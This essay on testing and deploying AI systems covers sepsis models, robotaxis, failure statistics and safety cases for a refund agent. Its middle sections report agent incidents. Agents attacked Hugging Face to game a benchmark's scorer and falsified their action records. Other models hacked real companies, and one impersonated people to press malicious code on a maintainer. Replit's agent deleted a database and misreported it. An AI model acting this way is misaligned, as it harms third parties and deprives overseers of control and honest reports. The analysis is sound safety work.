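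*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and found an AUROC of only 0.63. At a threshold that Epic recommended, the model would have raised alerts for 6,971 stays. Of these, 843 involved sepsis, so about seven in eight alerts would have been false. The model would have missed the other 1,709 cases of sepsis, about two thirds of the total.

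Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before using it. Tuning the threshold changes the balance between missed cases and false alarms, but it can't change the AUROC, which is calculated across all thresholds. A more plausible explanation is that Epic's test measured the wrong thing. The test defined sepsis partly by billing codes, and the model used signs that doctors had already begun treatment, such as orders for antibiotics. A model can score well on such a test without giving doctors an early warning.

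*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) tested this more directly. The model's AUROC was 0.87 with scores from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 with only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53, barely better than guessing, with only scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture. The model seems to have depended heavily on doctors' suspicions. Epic had released a revised version in 2022, with a more standard definition of sepsis, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data.

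### Doctors who get used to help

An AI system can also affect how people work when they aren't using it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for growths in the bowel that could become cancer, and some clinics use software that highlights possible growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied examinations done without such software at four Polish centres that had introduced it. Doctors found at least one of these growths in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the software arrived and 22.4% in the three months after.

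The doctors had probably come to rely on the highlighting. But Budzyń and colleagues didn't assign examinations at random, so the patients examined without AI may have differed between the two periods. If the doctors did come to rely on it, the failure arose from how they used the system, and no test of the software alone could detect it. A hospital would notice it only by continuing to measure how well its doctors perform without AI. The shop's staff could likewise get worse at judging refunds if the agent leaves them only a few to judge.

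### Why these cases don't give a failure rate

People hear about failures far more often than about uneventful successes. A film of a robotaxi swerving past the police spreads widely, while nobody posts the thousands of trips that went normally. Let f be the share of uses that fail, a the chance that a failure becomes public and b the chance that a success does. The share of failures among public cases is then

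$$\frac{fa}{fa + (1-f)b}.$$

If a system succeeds 99.9% of the time, and half of its failures but only one in 10,000 of its successes become public, about 83% of the public cases will be failures.

Raw accident counts can mislead for a similar reason. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added cars, while its crash rate per million miles fell.

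Failures can also go unnoticed when nothing records them. School buses in Austin carry cameras that record cars passing them, so violations there were likely to be noticed. The sepsis cases that Epic's model missed were not recorded this way. Each missed patient looked like any other patient who got worse, and it took a study of more than 38,000 hospital stays to show how many there were. Greater news coverage of robotaxis than of hospital software is therefore not evidence that robotaxis fail more often.

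The refund shop will hear from customers whose claims the agent wrongly refuses, but not from those it wrongly pays. If the managers judged the agent by complaints, they would conclude that it was too strict, and might change its instructions so that it paid even more false claims. To find out how often it makes each mistake, they need to have staff check a random sample of all its decisions.

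## Failures of software agents on live systems

Software agents can spend money, delete records and break into other computers. Many of their mistakes have the same causes as the accidents with cars and hospital software, but some recent incidents call for a further distinction. An agent may do harm because it has misunderstood something, such as whose computer it is using, or because it understands well enough but pursues something its operators didn't want, such as a higher score. One way to tell these apart is to ask whether the agent would have stopped if someone had corrected its mistake.

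### A chatbot, some eggs and a database

In 2023 New York City launched a chatbot to answer questions from business owners. In March 2024 the news site The Markup reported that the chatbot was advising them to break the law. It told users that landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers, that employers could take a share of their workers' tips, and that shops could refuse cash. Landlords and shopkeepers often need to know these rules, so the city could have found the errors by having lawyers check a sample of answers. It is fair to say that the chatbot did not understand the law. It described the rules fluently but incorrectly, and nothing suggests that it had any goal other than answering the question.

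In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at the Washington Post, asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, to find cheap eggs available for delivery. Operator bought a dozen for $31.43, including delivery and other charges. Fowler hadn't asked it to buy anything, and OpenAI had said that Operator would check with the user before a purchase. Operator may have read "find" as "buy", or it may have read the request correctly and skipped the check. One purchase isn't enough to tell which happened, but repeating the request with "don't buy anything" added would help.

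In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor, after he had told it to change nothing without permission. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, and when he asked for an explanation, it wrote that it had panicked. That explanation is weak evidence of anything like panic. But the agent could repeat the instruction it had broken, so it didn't lack the information. Either it failed to apply a rule that it could state, much like the models that defined a rhyme scheme and then broke it, or it gave finishing the job more weight than the rule. Replit then separated the live database from the one used for development, which helps in either case.

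Anthropic's office shop shows both kinds of failure. In 2025 the company and its partner Andon Labs had a Claude model choose the stock, set prices and deal with customers, most of whom were Anthropic employees. The model sold metal cubes at a loss and gave a discount to almost anyone who argued for one. When an employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense if nearly all the customers were staff, the model agreed and announced an end to discounts. Although it had the relevant fact and could reason about it, it was offering discounts again within days. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be helpful had made it too willing to grant customers' requests.

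In the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave them better tools and added another agent as chief executive. The shop mostly stopped losing money, although the chief executive approved far more requests for lenient treatment than it refused. At one point the agents planned to sign a contract to buy onions later at a fixed price, but they dropped the plan when someone told them that a 1958 American law bans trading in onion futures. Ignorance is a good explanation for this mistake because the correction worked, but that explanation doesn't fit the discounts.

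### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. In each task, an agent must break into a practice target through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of secret text, called a flag. Over several days, some of the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened from about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve through the specified weakness, and many agents with such tasks started looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had intended the agents to work in isolation, but they noticed traces of one another in a shared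 software store and turned it into a message board. About 1,200 agents used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents recognized that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and unethical. Under their instructions, only the specified weakness counted. At least one agent called the activity malicious and declined to take part, but more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand joined in.

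The agents were trying to get a passing score on tasks that they couldn't do. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic scorer would also read the record of each attempt and reject any flag obtained improperly. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated.

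So the agents did misunderstand the scorer. If someone had told them the truth about it, they would have had little reason to attack Hugging Face. But they would presumably still have cheated by submitting the calculated flags, so the correction would have changed their method but not their goal. Some agents also developed ways to falsify the record of their own actions, and at least 96 of the records contain small trials of this. An agent can't plan to fool a scorer without some grasp of what the scorer checks.

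"Pursuing the score" doesn't explain every agent's behavior, though, since some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were generally inclined to help each other, and one researcher told them that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases. An agent that joined late may also have treated messages from other agents as instructions. These explanations are compatible, since an agent could help because it had learned to cooperate, while the group as a whole was trying to cheat.

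The evidence about the agents' motives is limited. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove confidential details from their report, and they couldn't question the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents. The three of them had far too much material to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5%, to search and summarize it. They found that its summaries often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent being described, which would tend to make the agents look better. OpenAI has said that agents had used unauthorized message boards during training since May, so the behaviour was not limited to one week or one benchmark.

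### Real companies that looked like targets

After the intrusion became public, Anthropic searched its records and disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems in three incidents. It later found a fourth, from January. All four happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. The prompts also did not specify which systems the model was allowed to attack.

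At first Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to this error, because the models had regularly described the internet as a simulation. In its later assessment, it withdrew that conclusion and said it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs from the model's statements alone. By then, the researchers had replayed parts of the records many times, changing one detail at a time to see whether the model's actions changed. This experiment applied the correction test, and the result was different for each of the three models they studied closely.

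In an exercise with a fictional target, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a similar name. It recognized that the company was real, but assumed the attack was allowed because the names were similar and it could reach the company from the exercise. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. It had largely misread its permission, but it was also reckless, because it hardly ever questioned whether a real company had agreed to be attacked.

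An internal research model lost its target partway through an exercise, when the practice machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. While looking for the target, the model reached the real internet, tested at length whether it was real, and concluded that it was a sealed copy. It then broke into unrelated systems nearby, which it mistook for other competitors' targets, and stopped when it recognized a real company's name. The model did not reliably correct this apparently honest mistake. When Anthropic replayed the moment of recognition, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays.

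The model also read the evidence with a bias. A fresh copy, shown each observation separately, took 66% of them as signs of the real internet, while the original had read only 31% that way. When the instructions instead allowed the model to give up on a broken task without penalty, it did so every time within four turns of finding its target gone. Its behavior depended on whether it was permitted to stop, so the failure was not simply an inability to tell a real network from a copy.

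### How much correction Mythos 5 needed

In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, all of them probably security companies' automatic scanners. One of them leaked a password, which the model used to enter a company's live database. The model kept writing throughout the incident that it was in a simulation.

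Separate copies of Mythos 5 judged 79% of the same observations to be likely products of real systems, while the original clearly did so for about 1%. This weakens the case that the original's belief was reasonable because the prompt had ruled out internet access and a sufficiently elaborate simulation would look real. The researchers also added stronger signs of reality just before the model committed itself to the plan. These signs raised the share of replays in which it said that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it took unauthorized action in about 45% of replays with or without them.

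Mythos 5's stated probabilities don't excuse its actions. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that a gun is loaded shouldn't fire it at a stranger. When Mythos 5 stated that there was some chance of real harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it retracted this and said that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%.

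Plain statements worked better than hints. When a line said outright that the system was on the public internet and not a copy, the model never published the package by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do it. A reminder to leave other systems alone stopped the model 90% of the time if it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time if three of the model's turns came in between. The model could evidently understand the limit when it read it, but often didn't follow it after a few turns of its own work.

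"It did not understand" is therefore a poor description of Mythos 5, and "it knew and didn't care" is too strong. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and found weak signs of unspoken doubt about the simulation, which it considers inconclusive. It found no evidence that the model was trying to do anything except solve the exercise, or that it hid its actions. Anthropic calls the two faults biased reasoning and recklessness. The model could have shown both while sincerely holding a belief it had good reason to question.

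### Fake reviewers in a UK test

The same model was responsible for most of the unauthorized activity in tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of hacking exercises with seven models in July 2026. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and turned off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous hacking requests. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorized actions in total against real people and organizations.

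Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, spread over nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). The runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left public messages, accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. The percentages are therefore at best a rough guide to how often a model would start such behaviour by itself.

In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It posed as several invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, and when someone challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused to accept the code. AISI found no resulting harm but warned that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

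AISI says it has mixed evidence on whether the agents thought these people were part of the exercise. Covering its tracks suggests that an agent knows others would stop what it is doing, but an agent playing a hacker in a make-believe world might do the same. In its account of Sol's part in the tests, OpenAI says the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they couldn't, but didn't specify how they could use the internet. Even so, a careful person would not have taken permission to download tools as permission to deceive strangers.

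The programmer Simon Willison found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising", given the open internet access and disabled filters. These conditions made the attacks possible, but they don't explain why the agents chose them, since the agents stayed within bounds in 112 of the 122 runs. AISI thinks the task's difficulty contributed. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed without exceeding its limits. But an impossible task isn't the whole explanation, because agents also exceeded their limits in some runs where they had everything they needed for the intended solution.

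### Knowing a limit and keeping to it

Cheating on a test of hacking skill doesn't by itself show that these agents lacked understanding. An agent could see that cheating defeats the test's purpose and not care. Calling that a lack of understanding makes understanding include caring about the purpose, and we don't normally use the word that way about people. A student who steals an exam paper usually knows what exams are for, and if we say he doesn't understand them, we are likely to explain something he already knows.

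The choice of words matters because different words suggest different remedies. New York's chatbot needed correct information about the law, and Opus 4.7 would have benefited from a clear list of permitted targets. The agents that attacked Hugging Face already had a clear rule, but they needed training that didn't reward passing by whatever means worked, and barriers they couldn't get around. A more capable model will probably make fewer mistakes about the law, but greater skill may make a model with the wrong goal more dangerous.

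These incidents also extend the problem of a test that measures something other than the goal, because an agent can act on the test itself. Epic's sepsis test misled hospitals about its model, but the model did nothing to raise its score. OpenAI wanted to know whether its agents could exploit a particular weakness, but it measured this with a flag that the agents learned to calculate.

### GPT-6 Astra's 0% and 29.2%

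Developers have since tried to train this behaviour away and to test the results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for its new model, describes a test based on the Hugging Face incident. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible hacking task and checks whether the model goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48.2% of cases and Astra in none.

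On 28 September, less than four weeks later, AISI published a very different result. In a simulation, a pre-release version of Astra, again without the cyber classifiers, attacked targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs. These were supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that the real target will install. According to TNW, Sol made such attacks in 6.3% of runs.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
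|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: went beyond the authorized target | 48.2% | 0% |
| AISI: attacked out-of-scope simulated targets | 6.3% | 29.2% (pre-release) |

Chance can't plausibly explain the difference. If Astra had a 29.2% chance of breaking the rules on each attempt at OpenAI's test, it would get through even 20 attempts without a violation only about once in a thousand times ($0.708^{20} \approx 0.001$). Greater temptation in AISI's test isn't enough to explain it either, because that should have raised Sol's figure too. Sol's figure was much lower, and the two tests rank the models in opposite orders.

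Both results can be true because they measure behaviour in different situations. OpenAI based its test on an incident it had just spent weeks studying. If Astra's training included similar situations, the model may have learned to respect the boundary in those situations but not when the opportunity to cross it was a software project that strangers maintain. On 9 September, OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, to clarify how this test relates to the training and to the Hugging Face incident. In the update, OpenAI also warns that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

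Differences in hacking skill may explain part of the reversal. OpenAI's test counts any step beyond the authorized target, while AISI's figure, as TNW describes it, counts completed attacks, which require hacking skill. Suppose both models attempted an attack in 30% of runs, and Sol succeeded in 21% of its attempts and Astra in 97%. The results would be about 6.3% and 29.1%, almost exactly what AISI found, even though both models were equally willing to attack. The attempt rates are invented, but the example shows why a rate of completed attacks doesn't directly measure restraint.

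The versions also differed, and OpenAI may have improved the model before release. The missing filters are a weaker explanation. Filters block some of what a model tries to do, so removing them reveals its choices without changing what it has learned. Customers use Astra with the filters on, so they should expect fewer completed attacks than AISI saw.

Finally, Astra may have recognized either test as a test. It might have kept to the rules in OpenAI's because it noticed the trap, or broken them in AISI's because it noticed that no real person would be harmed. Anthropic had the same problem when it rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80% of runs. Anthropic's newer models did so in roughly 30%, and only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so the result doesn't show what they would do on a real network.

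OpenAI has other evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol. On computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, OpenAI reports unintended harmful outcomes in 2.4% of cases for Astra and 22.0% for Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. These results support a claim of general improvement much better than the 0% alone does, but they also show that Astra still misbehaves. Socket, a software security company, complains that the launch announcement left out independent test findings that are in the system card. In those tests, Astra invented identities to attack simulated maintainers, and sometimes asked for permission and then continued without receiving it.

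How often an agent exceeds its limits overall depends on how often it meets each kind of situation, and each test covers only one kind. If a company's work consisted only of situations like those in the two tests, Sol would exceed its limits less often than Astra only if more than about 68% of the work resembled AISI's test. Astra would therefore be the better choice for most mixtures, assuming violations in both kinds of situation were equally bad, but its violation rate would be well above zero unless nearly all the work resembled OpenAI's test. Real work contains many other situations, and no one has measured most of them.

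Reading an agent's reasoning might reveal problems that such tests miss, as it did at Hugging Face. But OpenAI found that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there. These findings come mostly from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring. Even so, investigators of a future incident may have less evidence than Wijk and colleagues did.

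The refund shop could test its own agent's restraint in several situations that differ in more than their wording. One customer might have a claim that no permitted action can resolve, another might offer the agent a staff password, and a third might need a refund above the agent's limit when nobody is available to approve it. In each case the right response is to stop and leave the ticket open. The shop should make sure that its instructions allow this and that its scoring doesn't penalize it.

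## Deciding whether to deploy, and whether that requires understanding

The refund shop's managers could agree about every test result and still disagree about whether to let the agent pay customers by itself. One might accept a good enough record on the kind of work the agent will do. Another might want a reason to expect sensible behaviour in cases the record doesn't include, and might call that reason understanding. A third might say the agent needs supervision, and staff can supervise it only if they can anticipate its mistakes.

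### The comparison with drugs

Doctors gave patients aspirin for more than seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it works. Regulators still approve drugs whose mechanism is uncertain if trials show they work and are safe enough. By the same reasoning, the shop doesn't need to know how its agent reaches decisions, or whether it understands them, as long as the decisions are good.

This is a strong argument against always requiring understanding. A convincing account of how a treatment works can be wrong, while a trial measures what the treatment does. But a regulator approves a fixed substance, at stated doses, for stated conditions, and human bodies change slowly. The shop's supplier may replace the model every few months, and customers may learn to trick the agent. The comparison therefore supports using one version of the agent for a stated range of requests, with continued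 checks, but not letting it handle whatever comes up.

### Cases that no record covers

A record of how the agent handled a random sample of live requests can partly justify trusting it with requests unlike any in the tests, because the sample contains surprises about as often as the work itself does. If 1% of requests are unlike anything before, 1,000 live requests will include about ten of them. If the agent handles all ten correctly, that is weak evidence that it can cope with surprises, since ten successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%. The record becomes useless when the source of the surprises changes, for example when a manufacturer recalls a product and hundreds of customers write in about it.

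For those cases the shop needs other grounds. Understanding in Dennett's sense would be one, because an agent whose competence survives misleading cues and changed policies is more likely to cope with a recall. Understanding in Searle's sense would not help, because it predicts nothing about behaviour. But even understanding in Dennett's sense isn't enough, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face knew that the attack was outside their task.

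Understanding isn't always necessary either, because the shop can limit what happens when the agent faces an unfamiliar situation. The shop can send every request about a recalled product to staff and cap what the agent pays.

Aviation shows how far such measures can go. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US regulator's target of no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating this through flight hours alone would take about three billion hours without a catastrophe, so engineers instead analyse how each part can fail and add backups. Their understanding of the aeroplane justifies trusting it. Nobody can yet analyse a large language model like this, because research on models' internals explains only narrow behaviours. But engineers can analyse the ordinary software around the model, such as a payment system that rejects any refund above 100.

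### Mistakes that people can anticipate

People usually try a model on a few questions and then use it wherever they expect it to do well. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) shows that a better model can therefore give worse results. In its example, one model can answer only arithmetic questions, and another can also do multivariable calculus but fails at simpler single-variable calculus. A user may correctly conclude that the first model is good only for arithmetic and use it only for that, but after seeing the second do multivariable calculus, she may trust it with all of mathematics. If she then asks the second model equal numbers of the three kinds of question, it gets a third of them wrong.

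Vafa and colleagues studied how people generalize from a model's answers. They asked people how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and asked again. They collected 18,972 such judgments on questions from 79 benchmark tasks. They then trained BERT, a small language model, to predict when people would change their minds, and used it to estimate people's expectations of eight larger models. GPT-4 got the lowest score of the eight for a cautious user, defined as someone who relies on a model only when at least 99% sure it will answer correctly.

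That ranking is weak evidence that more capable models are harder to supervise. At the 99% setting, the score is almost entirely the average doubt that people would have had about the questions the model got wrong. It was about 38% for GPT-4 and 39% for Alpaca, the model with the highest score. The scores came from only 500 sampled pairs of questions, so the difference could be chance. The score also doesn't reflect GPT-4's lower error rate. All eight models date from 2023 or earlier, and people may have since learned what to expect from language models.

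People also doubted every model too little, which is more worrying. On questions that a model got wrong, people would on average have given it about a 60% chance of being right. For instance, Llama-2 correctly tracked a football player's position through several swaps, then failed on a nearly identical problem. Someone who had seen the first answer would have had little reason to check the second.

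This is a good argument against letting staff use intuition to choose which of the agent's decisions to check. It doesn't apply if they check every decision, although that takes more time, and people who mostly see correct decisions may stop looking carefully. Staff can also use records to learn which requests the agent tends to get wrong. A cap on payments limits the damage from a mistake whether or not anybody expected it.

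### What a clean record proves

Suppose the agent handles n requests without some particular kind of failure. If the true failure rate is p, and the requests are independent and representative of the work, the chance of a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

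A perfect score on 1,000 items therefore bounds the failure rate at about 0.3%. For a shop with 10,000 refund requests a year, that still allows 30 failures. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials, or three years of the shop's requests. (A bound calculated this way will be too low at most 5% of the time.)

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the shop would need roughly 47,000 trials instead of 30,000. It can't fix the fault and continue the count, because the repaired agent is a different system. It also can't repeat the test and report the first clean run, because with a true failure rate of 0.3%, one in twenty runs of 1,000 trials would be clean by luck.

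### Driving hundreds of millions of miles

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock made the same calculation for driverless cars. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a car was at least that safe, a company would have to drive it 275 million miles without a death. Covering that distance would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph.

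The other questions they asked were harder to answer.

| What the company wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| Rate to within 20%, if it equals human drivers' | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| Rate 20% lower than human drivers', with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

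Common harms are much easier to test for than rare ones. Comparing self-driving cars with human drivers is also fair only if the cars meet the same conditions in testing as human drivers do, and equally often, as Thomas (2016) points out in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a post on a system safety mailing list.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies couldn't prove self-driving cars safe by test-driving them before release. They recommended other forms of testing, pilot projects, and regulations designed to change as evidence came in. Google had similar plans at the time. According to IEEE Spectrum's *We Might Never Have Proof That Autonomous Cars Are Safe*, the company intended to start with cars for sunny weather and wide-open roads.

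Google's project later became Waymo, which has driven almost the distance in RAND's calculation. Waymo's *Safety Impact* page reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Waymo drove these miles while expanding a public service, so most of the evidence came after people had started to rely on the cars. The figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected from human drivers over the same distance. That is strong evidence about serious crashes on surface streets, but the page doesn't count deaths separately, and its comparison excludes freeways.

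A reply on the same mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, criticizes the RAND calculation for ignoring everything about a car except its miles. Nobody would put a car on the road without earlier reasons for confidence, so the driving should be judged by how much it adds to them. Suppose the managers think the agent's rate of a serious failure is either 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000. If they begin 50% confident in the lower rate, 1,000 requests without that failure raise their confidence to 71%. If other evidence has already made them 90% confident, the same record raises it to 96%. Tests on changed policies, an inspection of the software, and knowledge of how the model works can all contribute to that initial confidence. A record and an understanding of the system are therefore complementary, and the rarer the failure, the more a decision depends on evidence other than the record.

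### When the agent or its work changes

The 3/n bound applies only to the version of the agent the shop tested. An update can introduce a new fault, as one did with Waymo's cars and school buses. The shop's supplier will almost certainly update the model during the three years needed to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. The shop could count earlier requests only if it had good reason to believe the update left the failure rate unchanged.

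A change in the work weakens the bound even if the agent stays the same. Suppose a share s of requests is of a new kind, and the agent might fail on all of them. The upper bound on the overall failure rate is then about

$$(1-s)\frac{3}{n} + s.$$

After an agent completes 1,000 trials without a failure, a change affecting 2% of requests raises the upper bound on its failure rate from 0.3% to about 2.3%. The agent will probably fail less often than that, but the earlier trials don't show that it will.

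Fraud is worse because thieves choose their requests. A flaw that one ordinary request in 10,000 would trigger is a minor problem until a thief finds it and exploits it fifty times in an afternoon. Testing on ordinary requests can't rule this out, however many the shop tries, so the shop needs to limit how much it can lose.

### Setting limits for the refund agent

The managers should first state the conditions of use. They might allow the agent to handle requests in English for refunds of up to 100 on goods sold in the last 90 days, using one model version and one set of instructions. Staff would handle everything else.

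Next they list the possible harms and set a tolerable rate for each. The staff's current error rates are a sensible starting point. Suppose an audit finds that staff wrongly refuse 6% of requests and wrongly pay 3%, and the managers decide the agent must do no worse. They consider revealing another customer's details much more serious and will tolerate it at most once in 10,000 requests. Their agent got 25 of its 500 test requests wrong. Suppose 18 were wrong refusals, seven were wrong payments, and none revealed anyone's details.

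| Harm | Tolerable rate | Cases in 500 | 95% upper bound | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a fair claim | 6% | 18 | 5.3% | Allow, with an appeal to staff |
| Paying a false claim | 3% | 7 | 2.6% | Allow, with a daily cap |
| Revealing another customer's details | 0.01% | 0 | 0.6% | Block access to other customers' records |

The agent's clean record on customers' details is the least adequate of the three, because the bound is sixty times the tolerable rate. Testing the agent more would take too long, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere. If the shop's software shows the agent only the record of the customer it has verified, a leak happens only if the agent tries to reveal another customer's details and the software also fails. Even if the agent tried in 0.6% of requests, a barrier that failed one time in 1,000 would reduce leaks to about six in a million requests. This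 assumes that the two failures are independent, which they wouldn't be if the agent searched for weaknesses in the barrier. The shop should therefore test the barrier against deliberate attempts to get through it.

The managers then restrict what the agent may do without asking. It doesn't need to change customers' bank details, create accounts or alter the returns policy, so it shouldn't have tools for these tasks. Capping refunds at twice a normal day's total would limit the loss if someone tricked the agent. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), written for NIST by researchers who measured agents' reliability, emphasizes ways to undo an agent's actions, especially when nobody reviews them first. The shop could hold each payment for a day so that staff can cancel it.

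The agent's authority can then grow in stages. At first, staff decide every request as before, while the software records the agent's decision without showing it to them, so that it can't influence theirs. Next, the agent proposes decisions and staff approve them. It might then pay refunds of up to 20 by itself, and eventually up to 100. With about 27 requests a day, the shop could collect 300 requests in eleven days, enough to bound the chance of a failure at 1% if none occurs. Bounding it at 0.1% would take about sixteen weeks. The managers should expect each increase in authority to change the requests the agent receives, because a refund of 100 attracts more thieves than a refund of 20. A good record at one stage justifies trying the next one under close watch, but it doesn't show that the next stage is safe.

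Finally, they decide in advance what would make them withdraw the agent. A single disclosure of another customer's details might be enough. Staff could also check 100 random decisions each month and suspend the agent if eight or more were wrong payments. An agent at the 3% limit would be suspended by chance in about 1% of checks. But if its rate doubled to 6%, each check would lead to suspension only about a quarter of the time, so the shop also needs a lower threshold at which someone investigates. When the agent moves to a new model version, it should return to an earlier stage until it passes the tests again. To keep withdrawal practical, the shop also needs enough staff who still judge refunds regularly.

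### What the law and official guidance ask for

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their life. Developers must state a system's accuracy in its instructions for use, but the Act sets no general minimum. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its abilities and limits and to stop it, but the Act doesn't require the system itself to understand anything.

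These duties have been delayed, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. An ordinary refund agent is probably not high-risk under the Act, but a shop can still be liable for what its agent tells people. The Princeton researchers cite a 2024 case in which a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's wrong information.

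American guidance is voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a draft from January 2026 that covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. NIST says such tests can't meet every aim of an evaluation. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes an August draft that is closer to what the shop needs. That draft sets out four stages for building an assessment from an organization's own objectives.

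Guidance on what to do after release is less developed. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report based on three workshops and 87 papers, concludes that monitoring is necessary because tests before release take place in controlled conditions. But it identifies few established methods and lists how often to monitor as an open question. The shop's monthly check is therefore a judgment about its own risks rather than a recognized standard.

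### What a safety case adds

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Waymo describes its crash statistics as a check on past performance and says it uses a safety case to judge whether its cars are ready.

For the refund agent, the main claim might be that it can pay refunds of up to 100 without causing more harm than staff do. Separate arguments about wrong refusals, wrong payments and disclosures would support this claim. The argument about disclosures would rest on the barrier in the shop's software and the results of attempts to break through it.

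Writing down the safety case makes gaps in its argument easier to see. For example, the evidence on wrong payments comes from last year's requests, but the claim is about next year's, so a critic can ask why the evidence should still apply. The document also records the shop's assumptions, such as that the agent can see only one customer's record. If an engineer later gives the agent a search tool that covers all customers, the argument about disclosures fails, even if the agent has never revealed anything.

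A safety case can't make up for missing evidence, and the organization that wants to use the system usually writes the case itself. The shop should give its case to someone who didn't build the agent and who has the authority to refuse deployment.
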